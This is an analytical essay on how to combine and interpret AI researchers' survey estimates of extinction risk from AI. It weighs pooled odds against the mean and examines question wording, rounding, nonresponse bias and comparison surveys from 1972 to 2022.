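Whether pooled odds are better than the mean depends largely on why the answers differ. Suppose the researchers are all estimating the same quantity and each misjudges its odds by a random factor, too high as often as too low. If the best estimate is 3%, half might put the odds ten times too high and answer 23.6%, while the other half put them ten times too low and answer 0.3%. The mean is then 12%, four times too high, while pooled odds give exactly 3% because the factors cancel.

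Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, built a method for combining forecasts on an assumption of this kind. In their model, each forecaster's log-odds are the correct log-odds shrunk toward zero, plus random error. Under that model, the best way to combine the forecasts is to take the geometric mean of the odds and raise it to a power greater than one, which moves the result further from 50%. They tested the method on 69 geopolitical questions answered by more than 1,300 forecasters, and it was more accurate than several widely used alternatives.

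The result is moved away from 50% because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. If ten people with separate pieces of evidence all say 20%, someone who had all ten pieces would probably give a lower figure. Researchers who attend the same conferences and read the same papers draw on much the same evidence, so there is less reason to think that the group knows more than its members. The result depends heavily on the size of the adjustment. With a power of 2, the 5.7% from the ten invented answers becomes 0.4%.

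Forecasting extinction also differs from forecasting geopolitics. Tournament questions, such as whether a leader will leave office by a given date, resolve within months, so organisers can score the forecasters and forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Forecasters can often start from similar past events too. Nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction, and no record shows whether researchers' answers differ from the right value by random factors or are mostly wrong in the same direction. The success of pooled odds on resolved questions is evidence that they are a sensible way to combine noisy guesses, but much weaker evidence that the extinction answers are noisy guesses of the same sort.

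Pooled odds also have a formal advantage called external Bayesianity, which Genest and Zidek (1986) discuss in *Combining Probability Distributions*, a review of the mathematics of combining opinions. Suppose a group of experts learns something new, and all agree on how strongly it supports one conclusion over another. A method is externally Bayesian if the result is the same whether the experts pool their opinions and then adjust the pooled opinion for the news, or each adjust their own opinion first and then pool.

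Suppose the researchers who gave the ten invented answers see a result that they all agree doubles the odds of extinction. Pooling their odds gives 5.7% before the result and 10.8% after it, whether the odds are doubled before or after pooling. With the mean, the order matters. Averaging first gives 17.4%, which becomes 29.7% when the odds double, but if each researcher updates first, the mean of the ten new answers is only 23.4%.

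Defenders of the mean reply that if it represents uncertainty about which researcher is right, the new evidence should also change how much weight each researcher gets. The worried researchers gave the evidence a higher probability before it appeared, so they should now get more weight. An official who updates both the answers and the weights by the usual rules of probability gets 29.7%, whether the averaging comes before or after the update. The mean is inconsistent only if the weights stay equal regardless of the evidence, but everyone does keep them equal for the AI Impacts survey, which uses a new sample each time.

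When there are more than two outcomes, the pooled estimate for extinction can depend on whether the other outcomes are pooled separately or combined. Suppose one researcher gives 10% to extinction, 80% to a good future and 10% to a bad future without extinction, and another gives 10%, 10% and 80%. Pooling their odds for extinction alone gives 10%. Taking the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 15% for extinction, because the researchers' disagreement about the other two outcomes lowers the geometric means for those outcomes. The mean gives 10% either way. This matters for the ESPAI, which asks about five outcomes in one place and a single outcome in another.

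Pooled odds depend heavily on whether a sceptic answers 0.1% or 0.0001%, although few people have any feeling for the difference. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy might choose either number, or zero, fairly arbitrarily. These choices hardly affect the mean, which is an advantage when a question asks people to estimate something far outside their experience.

Someone who thinks the spread in answers is mostly error around a shared estimate has reason to prefer pooled odds or the median, while someone who thinks it reflects rival views, one of which may be right, has reason to prefer the mean. The two approaches give answers that differ by a factor of about three. A survey that asks each person for one number cannot show which explanation is correct.

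### Should anyone combine the answers at all?

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has spent much of his career collecting expert judgements for public policy, doubts that analysts should seek a single figure when experts disagree about how the world works. In *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014), he advises them to work through the decision separately for each expert's view and see whether the conclusion changes. In *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996), which grew out of work on climate change, David Keith had similarly objected that the share of experts who hold a theory is not the probability that the theory is true.

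Keith objects to the central assumption of the argument for the mean, that the proportion of researchers who hold a view is the chance that the view is right. If 26% of researchers give estimates of 25% or more, it does not follow that an official should be 26% confident in whatever theory is behind those estimates.

Morgan objects that a combined number may describe none of the futures that researchers expect. Suppose that some researchers think AI systems will remain tools that people can switch off, and put the risk at 0.1%. Others think the systems will eventually pursue goals of their own, and put it at 60%. An average of 17% describes neither future, and it may also lead to poor policy. If the first group is right, almost any spending on the problem is wasted, and if the second is right, a moderate programme is far too small. The sensible next step may be to find out which group is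 right, but an average hides the need to do so.

Some of the researchers' other answers suggest that their estimates differ partly because they hold incompatible theories about the risk. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Respondents were not nearly unanimous on any trait, including the one they considered least likely, taking actions to gain power, which is a central step in one well-known argument for extinction risk. This is evidence that they disagree about a mechanism. But respondents give only a probability when they answer the direct question about extinction, so nobody can tell how many of the high or low answers rest on a definite theory. Kauk asked language models for a likely cause and a brief explanation along with their estimates, and a future survey could ask people for the same.

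In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a post in her newsletter Not-Ship, Shendruk (2026) discusses a statement by Anthropic's head of alignment science that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%. She argues that the figure lends scientific authority to a claim without data behind it. She is criticizing an individual estimate, but if each estimate lacks support, an average of 1,489 of them does too. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts warns in its report that even experts may be inaccurate about an unprecedented future risk, and that readers should handle the figures with care.

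One reply to these objections is that everyone who acts on a risk relies on a probability, whether or not they write it down. A government that spends nothing on preventing extinction behaves as though the risk were negligible or beyond its power to reduce. If it refuses to combine the experts' views, someone still has to decide how much attention each view gets, and will probably do so without explaining how. Grace and colleagues defend their survey in a similar way, arguing that educated guesses are unreliable but that everyone must rely on them.

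The other reply is that Morgan's procedure often leads back to a number, because an official who works through the decision for each expert may find that their recommendations differ and have to choose between them. How often that happens depends on the cost of the measure. A measure that removes the whole risk is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is greater than the cost divided by the loss. If the cost is 0.5% of the loss, nine of the ten invented researchers would pay it, and so would someone who used any of the four summaries. If the cost is 12% of the loss, only three of the ten would pay it, as would someone who used the mean of 17.4%, but not someone who used the median, the trimmed mean or the pooled odds.

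This supports a reader's comment under Hanania's article, which argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for much the same policy, namely reducing the risk by several orders of magnitude. That is plausible for cheap measures, given how large the loss would be. But few measures would remove the whole risk. A measure that removes a hundredth of it must cost at most a hundredth as much to be worthwhile at the same probability, so one that costs 0.12% of the loss is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is above 12%. For expensive measures with small effects, the choice between the median and the mean can decide whether they are worthwhile.

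Another comment under the same article describes a problem that no method of averaging can remove. Some respondents may have given low estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. It would then be a mistake to use those estimates to argue that restrictions are unnecessary. An official deciding on a measure needs two probabilities, one with the measure in place and one without it. Respondents to the direct question give only one, based on their own guesses about what governments will do, so neither the mean nor the median of their answers is quite what the official needs.

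## Are the high figures firm beliefs or effects of how the question is asked?

In 2023, researchers were randomly assigned to different wordings of the direct question. Those asked about a catastrophe caused by loss of control of AI gave higher probabilities (median 10%, mean 19.4%) than those asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in general (median 5%, mean 16.2%). These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

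Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gap between the means. With 1,321 and 661 people in the groups, its standard error is about 1.2 points, so chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The much smaller groups in 2022 differed in the same direction, by 4.8 points.

One likely cause is that people find a specific story easier to picture than a general category. In the 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and another the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although any flood that fit its question would also fit the first group's. A hurried reader may also take the inability to control AI for granted, because the question opens with it, and estimate only the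 chance of what would follow. Grace reports that AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which should have exposed serious misreadings but perhaps not one this subtle.

The hundred-year limit caused no such contradiction. The mean fell to 14.4%, a drop small enough to be chance, and the median stayed at 5%. The share of researchers who gave 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, a drop unlikely to be chance, so at least some respondents noticed the limit. People who think the danger, if it comes, will come this century would be expected to lower their estimates only slightly.

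Elsewhere in the survey the wording mattered far more. Researchers asked when machines could outperform humans at every task gave a combined estimate of 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave 2116, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference. Researchers who named a year for each of several probabilities estimated that HLMI was 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each of several years estimated 34 years. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

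The extinction answers are fairly steady across the three wordings. Under each one, at least half of the researchers gave 5% or more, and at least 41% gave 10% or more. Wording affects the answers enough that the difference between a 5% median and a 10% median isn't a reliable measurement, but not enough to explain why so many researchers gave a sizable figure at all. However, all three wordings ask for a single percentage, so comparing them can't show whether that format affects the answers.

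### One outcome or five

The five-outcome question is a partial test. It asks respondents to assume HLMI exists, and its "extremely bad" outcome includes more than extinction, so they should give that outcome at least as high a probability as they give extinction in the direct question. But its mean in 2023 was 9%, little more than half the mean for the general wording of the direct question.

The question format probably explains much of the gap. Respondents who want to put 30% on "extremely bad" must take that 30% from the four other outcomes listed. The direct question mentions only the catastrophe, so respondents have to think of the alternatives themselves. The format also affects the answers of people who have no idea. If they split their probability evenly, they give the worst outcome 20% when there are five options and 50% when the choice is "yes" or "no".

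Asking respondents to divide their probability among five outcomes can also bias their answers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who marked several probabilities on one line and seemed to drift towards marks that looked well spaced. Researchers who fill in five boxes may do something similar, putting a few per cent in a box they would otherwise leave empty and trimming one that looks too full. That would pull very low and very high answers towards the middle. The results are consistent with this, since the share of respondents giving 25% or more was far smaller on the five-outcome question than on the loss-of-control wording, but the median was still 5%.

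Some of the gap may come from a real difference in meaning, because some people may not count disempowerment as extremely bad. One limitation Grace lists is that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment or other disasters. Some respondents named other outcomes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about things other than extinction. So 16.2% is probably too high as a mean estimate for extinction alone.

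### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million will usually type 0% or 1%. Grace would not be surprised if many of those entries stood for tiny fractions of a per cent, but says this would not affect the median and would barely affect the mean. The lowest quarter of the answers are probably all 1% or less, in which case they add at most a quarter of a percentage point to the mean.

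Practised forecasters also give estimates of exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a post about a forecasting tournament on global catastrophes, found several, most of them from superforecasters. Its author supposed that they had rounded down an astronomically low risk.

Rounding matters more at 5%, because many people in the middle of the range may share the same small error. Up to 28% of the researchers who read the general wording answered above 1% but below 10%, and most of them probably wrote 5%. If all of them meant something like 2%, the median would fall from 5% to 2%, while the mean would drop by less than one point.

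Some answers of 50% may raise the mean without expressing a firm belief. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have argued that people who answer 50% often mean "fifty-fifty" as a way of saying that they don't know. If a tenth of the researchers wrote 50% for this reason, they would contribute 5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean, and the mean of everyone else would be 12.4%. The median would still be 5% without them, because removing a tenth of the group from above the middle makes the old 45th percentile the new median, and Grace reports that the 45th percentile of the direct answers is also 5%.

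The figure of a tenth is only an illustration. Given the published mean, at most about a fifth of the researchers can have answered 50%, and some of them will have given it as a sincere estimate. Someone who finds the arguments for and against catastrophe equally convincing has good reason to answer 50%.

### The experiment with rare events

All of these effects are much smaller than one that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found among members of the public. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of global disasters. For comparison, the institute put the same questions to 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay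 between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the specialists (6% and 3%).

The institute then asked the same people again, this time showing them the probabilities of ten events. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a tossed coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes a US president. Participants answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The AI figure was 600,000 times lower than the 2% that the same group had given before.

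The institute changed the examples and the format at the same time, so it's unclear from the result which change mattered. Commenters on the announcement suggested testing them separately, either by listing the same rare events as percentages, with 0.0003% for lightning, or by asking for answers in the form "1 in X" after a list of ordinary events, such as a die landing on five.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a September 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. The institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several participants simply chose the lowest probability left. Karger says they may be very poor judges of probability, or may just want to express that the risk is very low. If they only wanted the lowest number on offer, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million was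 their real estimate.

The 1-in-X format also creates errors. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may judge by the size of the denominator and think 1 in 700 is a greater chance than 1 in 500. A participant who made that mistake could have written a large X to express a serious worry.

Karger gives an example of how loosely people use percentages. A New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said that she had to be an optimist, then offered about 15%. Hearing the probability of another rare event may help people make better estimates. During the interview, Karger's host guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in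 70,000, closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. But her guess could be checked against recorded deaths, which isn't possible for an estimate of extinction.

There is good reason to distrust the lower figures as well. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a tiny probability is suspect when it is much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Suppose someone's argument that AI can't cause extinction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the risk is 1% if it does. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the public's second answer of 1 in 30 million. Few of the 912 graduates can have had an argument reliable enough to support that answer.

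In the 2024 interview, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried this with superforecasters or specialists. Writing in 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, the institute's own. An employee of the institute, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible than the public, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much weaker and still be large. An effect a thousand times weaker would still divide estimates by 600, turning 5% into about 1 in 12,000.

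Grace gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who write 5% mean something minuscule. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%. If 5% means less than 1%, it is also unclear what the many answers of 10% and 50% mean. It would be strange if many researchers believed the chance was above 10% and hardly any believed it was around 5%. She adds that people who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures.

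Her argument about whole numbers is a good reply to the idea that people were simply rounding. It is weaker against the possibility that people use 5% as a figure of speech for "unlikely", as many of the college graduates probably did when they first answered. Her argument about the rest of the distribution is stronger, at least for the high answers. Khan's 15% shows that a person can mean "low" by a number in the teens, but it is hard to believe that anyone means "low" by 60%. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents at some scale and hope that training in quantitative work reduces it, but no one has yet run the experiment on researchers.

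### Were the researchers guessing?

A more basic criticism is that the respondents had not thought hard enough for their answers to mean much. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes and covers dozens of topics, and the direct question comes near the end. Only about one in ten respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some critics go further and argue that more thought would not help, because even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI.

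Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts concede much of this. They acknowledge that specialists often forecast badly in their own subjects, that they know of no special forecasting skill among their respondents, and that when answers differ this widely, few can be close to the truth. Everyone has to rely on guesses, the defence goes, and Grace adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She would rather see people respond to the figures with urgent, dedicated analysis than act on the exact numbers.

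Some of the researchers' other answers help show whether their risk estimates express beliefs, because those answers involve no probabilities and so avoid the problems of percentages. In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 respondents who answered a question about AI safety research wanted society to give it a higher priority. After reading a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

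Other verbal answers showed less concern. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on Russell's problem today than on other problems in AI. Of the 671 who gave an opinion on why people worry about future risks from AI, 55% attributed the worry largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Together, the verbal answers suggest a real but moderate concern in much of the field, which would be hard to explain if the percentages were only an effect of the question format. But they don't show whether a respondent would put the risk at 1% or 20%.

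The institute's tournament gives some evidence that longer reflection doesn't always lower high estimates, as it might if they were only first thoughts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. The specialists began more worried about AI than the superforecasters and remained so. But they had volunteered to spend months debating existential risk, so the stability of their views is weak evidence about conference authors who spent half a minute on a survey question.

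### Which errors matter most

The table compares the effects with the 2023 results for the general wording, which had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The third and fourth rows are hypothetical cases to show how much such errors could matter.

| Effect | Direction | Change in the mean | Change in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming loss of control as the cause | up | 3.2 points | 5% to 10% |
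| Offering five outcomes instead of one | down | about 7 points | none |
| A tenth of respondents writing 50% for "I don't know" | up | about 4 points | none |
| Everyone between 1% and 10% writing 5% for 2% | up | less than 1 point | 2% to 5% |
| Asking for percentages without examples of rare events | up among the public | unknown for researchers | unknown for researchers |

Most of the errors raise the estimates. Answers of 50% from people who don't know affect the mean more than the median, while habits that many people share, such as writing 5% for "unlikely", affect the median more. If researchers responded to examples of rare events as the public did, both figures would fall sharply, although the mean would fall less if the most worried respondents kept their answers.

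Answers between 10% and 20% are the weakest evidence that a large group of researchers is worried, because someone casually saying "unlikely" and someone making a considered estimate could both give a number in that range. Roughly a quarter of researchers gave 20% or more, and some of them may have written 50% because they had no idea. But about one researcher in twenty gave 70% or more, and neither ignorance nor a loose way of saying "unlikely" naturally explains those answers.

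## Are worried researchers more likely to reply?

The high estimates represent the field only if the researchers who gave them were about as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts invited answered in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace describes the 2016 rate as somewhat higher than the 2023 rate. The 2023 rate includes anyone who answered at least one question, and 14% of those invited reached the last question.

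These rates are ordinary for surveys of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and about 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, 524 of the 2,652 people contacted replied (20%), and in a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 327 people from a target population of 6,323 took part (5%). But a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a large error, since the same kinds of people may avoid all such surveys.

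### What a low rate allows

In 2024, 51% of those who answered the direct question gave an estimate of 10% or more. The response rate was 10%, so they made up only about 5% of everyone invited. Because nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered, the share in the whole group could be anywhere from 5%, if none of them would have given 10% or more, to 95%, if all of them would. With a response rate of 60%, the range would be 31% to 71%.

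Some medical journals set a minimum response rate to limit this kind of bias. A critic of the 2023 survey, commenting under a post by AI Impacts, noted that JAMA asks for more than 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%. The critic argued that there was good reason to expect some bias in the survey, and that its 15% response rate was too low to rule it out.

A low response rate isn't evidence of bias. The error in a survey's average is the share of people who did not reply, multiplied by the difference between the average answer of those who replied and the average the others would have given. If 60% reply and the difference is 30 points, the average is off by 12 points, but if 10% reply and the difference is 5 points, it is off by only 4.5. The bias therefore depends on whether a researcher's view of extinction affects the decision to reply.

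### How AI Impacts tried to prevent bias

Self-selection can have a large effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that used an adapted version of the general wording with the audience of an event at Harvard University. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. Self-selection is only one likely cause of the gap, because the audience was a different population and answered two years later by choosing from ranges.

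In 2023 AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection with its vague invitation and a $50 payment, and it sent at least four reminders. In 2022, later reminders raised the response rate from 8% to 9% to about 17%. Payment and reminders should reduce bias if they bring in people with no particular interest in the subject. The critic suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each, but AI Impacts had already tried $100 and found that, if anything, the response rate fell.

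The invitations did give the organisers' names and affiliations and link to earlier rounds, so a recipient who recognised the survey could guess that it would mention extinction. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says it was not a careful experiment. Response rates would also stay the same if a logo attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of others.

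In the 2023 survey, about 15% of those who looked at the questionnaire closed it without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have answered below 10%, including them would lower the share who gave 10% or more from 47% to 40%.

Few people who started the survey skipped the questions about extinction. In 2024, 1,489 of the 1,580 people in the analysis answered the direct question. If the other 91 had all answered below 10%, the share who gave 10% or more would have dropped from 51% to 48%, enough to push the median below 10%.

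Grace argues that if many unconcerned researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, more respondents should have quit on reaching those questions. This is reasonable, but people who have already spent a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire and expect $50 have a reason to finish it that people who delete the invitation don't have.

### What if worried researchers reply three times as often?

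In January 2024 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered the critic in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the post that had prompted the criticism. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, he wrote, then 40% of replies giving such an estimate would mean that only 20% of the field held that view.

Suppose 40 out of 100 replies come from worried researchers. If the other researchers are a third as likely to reply, their 60 replies should be weighted by three and count as 180. The worried share is then 40 out of 220, or 18%, close to Christiano's figure.

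The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let s be the share of worried researchers among the replies, t their share among everyone invited, and r how many times as likely they are to reply. The odds that a reply comes from a worried researcher are r times the odds that an invited person is worried:

s ÷ (1 − s) = r × t ÷ (1 − t)

Solving for the true share gives:

t = s ÷ (s + r(1 − s))

The overall response rate limits how large r can be, because no group can have a response rate above 100%. If 51% of the replies come from worried researchers, r could be as high as 19 at an overall response rate of 10%, but no higher than about 2.4 at 60%.

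The table applies the formula to the published shares.

| How often worried researchers reply compared with others | 2023 general wording, 10% or more | 2024 pooled, 10% or more | 2024 pooled, 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as often | 57% | 61% | 35% |
| Equally often (published shares) | 47% | 51% | 26% |
| 1.5 times as often | 37% | 41% | 19% |
| Twice as often | 31% | 34% | 15% |
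| Three times as often | 23% | 26% | 10% |
| Five times as often | 15% | 17% | 7% |

In the last column, "worried" covers only people who gave 25% or more, and everyone else replies at the same lower rate. If everyone who gave 10% or more replied three times as often as the rest, the true share at 25% or more would be 13%, not 10%.

If researchers who gave 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, correcting for this would move the 2024 median well below 10%, to the answer now at the 33rd percentile. That answer lies somewhere between 1%, the lower quartile that Hanania reports, and 10%. Any ratio of reply rates above 1.04 would bring the median below 10%, because it would put the share who gave 10% or more below half.

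The mean would also fall but remain substantial. If researchers whose estimates were 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true mean for 2024 would be between 9% and 12% instead of 18.2%, assuming that Hanania's quartiles apply to the pooled answers.

A small change in who replies could also account for the rise in worry between 2023 and 2024. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, while the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more, pooled across question wordings, rose from about 47% to 51%. That rise would have appeared without any change of opinion in the field if, for example, worried researchers had been as likely as others to reply in 2023 and 17% more likely in 2024.

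### How large is the ratio likely to be?

Christiano thinks it is implausible that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, and would be surprised if they were even twice as likely. The invitation mentioned only progress in AI, so worried people had no obvious reason to reply much more often. He also cites the "piranha problem", the statistical point that many separate influences can't all have large effects on the same outcome. If an opinion so loosely connected with the invitation doubled the response rate, we would expect many other traits to have large effects too. He expects the two response rates to differ by a factor of no more than about 1.5 in either direction, so if 40% of respondents are worried, the true share might be 30% or 50%.

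Nobody can directly measure whether worried researchers are more likely to reply without knowing what the people who did not reply believe. Instead, for the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare the careers and backgrounds of random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia.

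In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates, which is a generous summary of these figures. Because the average includes people in industry, researchers outside industry must have been at least 1.6 times as likely to reply as those in it. Differences that large are therefore possible, but a job in industry affects how much $50 and 15 minutes are worth to someone. An opinion about extinction has no such obvious connection to answering a survey about AI progress.

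Unequal response rates distort the results only if the groups hold different views. The 2023 median was 5% in both industry and academia, and seniority had little effect on the probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes. If a quarter of the people invited worked in industry, they would have made up about 15% of the replies. Even if the share of them who gave 10% or more differed from everyone else's by ten points, weighting them correctly would change the overall share by only one point. Another commenter on the AI Impacts post recommended this kind of weighting, but it can't correct for worry about extinction, because it works only for traits that organisers can look up.

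Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median on the direct question was 5%, the same as the whole group's. They are unlikely to have answered the questionnaire because of a worry they had hardly thought about, so highly motivated researchers did not produce the 5% median in 2023.

This evidence is less informative about the upper half of the answers, because respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject had a median of 9%. But only 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the subject, too few to account for most of the high estimates. Even if all of them gave 10% or more, leaving them out would reduce the share of 2023 respondents who did so from 47% to 41%.

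Some researchers may avoid the survey because they dislike what people do with its results. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link where people who did not want to take part could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent effects they expected the research to have, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace mentions that this could suggest around 10% of non-respondents stayed away for this reason, which she considers unlikely. If that were true, and all of those people would have answered below 10%, the share who gave 10% or more in 2024 would be 46% instead of 51%.

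These checks make a ratio of three hard to believe, but they do not rule out 1.5. At 1.5, about 41% of the field would have given an estimate of 10% or more in 2024. The minority giving 25% or more would be smaller than the survey suggests, but would still be 19% of the field.

### Bias in the other direction

Some of the missing replies probably make the field look less worried than it is. People in Asia replied less often than average, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates had a median of 10% on the direct question, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Weighting the answers to correct for this would raise the estimates slightly. Women also replied less often, and those who did reply expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so the survey may slightly exaggerate both hope and fear.

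According to Portfolio, AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers from the companies building the most advanced systems are underrepresented. No correction for response rates can fix this, because many of these researchers are never invited and the formula covers only people who were.

It is unclear whether their absence raises or lowers the figures. The industry group in the 2023 data includes anyone with a company job, so its median of 5% is a poor guide to views at the few companies at the frontier. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts,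 and that it acknowledges that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are therefore much more exposed to self-selection than the ESPAI.

Including these employees would probably not change the figures for the whole field much. Suppose they make up 5% of all researchers and the 2024 sample contained none of them. If 80% of them would have given 10% or more, the overall share would rise from 51% to 52%. If only 20% would have, it would fall to 49%. Their absence matters more for learning what the people building the most advanced systems believe, because the survey included too few of them to estimate their views.

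## Do other surveys and forecasting panels find the same minority?

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. He asked them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". The poll was small and used words instead of percentages, but it already showed a small minority who considered the risk very high.

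Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Michie's poll as a forerunner of their own, which they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The question is almost the same as ESPAI's five-outcome question, but its example of an "extremely bad" outcome is "existential catastrophe" instead of human extinction.

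| Group | Replies | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All four | 170 of 549 | 18% |

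The overall mean of 18% is close to the means for ESPAI's direct question, but it depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had arranged or hosted, and this group replied far more often than the other two. The average among the Greek association's members and the most-cited authors was about 7%, close to the 9% that ESPAI found for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023.

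Müller and Bostrom give only means for this question, so it is unclear whether a few high answers pulled the average up. They give fuller results for the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level. The median was 10%, the mean 19% and the standard deviation 24 points, much like the 2023 answers about extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a median of 10% and quartiles of 1% and 25% for a similar question from 2016. A long upper tail therefore seems common when researchers estimate the probability of something unprecedented, even if the question does not mention a disaster.

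The organisers also tried to find out what non-respondents believed. They wrote personally to 28 of them and got three answers, which they used only to compare predicted dates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

### The surveys of 2019 and 2022

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the five-outcome question in late 2019, and 373 answered it. Some had also taken part in the 2016 ESPAI. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016.

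That apparent large fall in worry may exaggerate a small shift, because the median jumps between round numbers. The medians for the other four outcomes had changed little. Zhang and colleagues also combined the probabilities into a single score for how good respondents expected the outcome to be. The 2019 score was slightly better than the 2016 score, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

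The 2019 medians are also an indirect sign of skew. From best outcome to worst, they were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, which add up to 75%. The five means must add up to 100%, so together they exceed the medians by 25 points. Some of that excess probably belongs to "extremely bad" outcomes, because their median was so low, but the amount can't be worked out from the medians.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Instead of giving probabilities, respondents marked about thirty contested statements "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". One statement was that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents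 in the target group, 36% agreed or weakly agreed.

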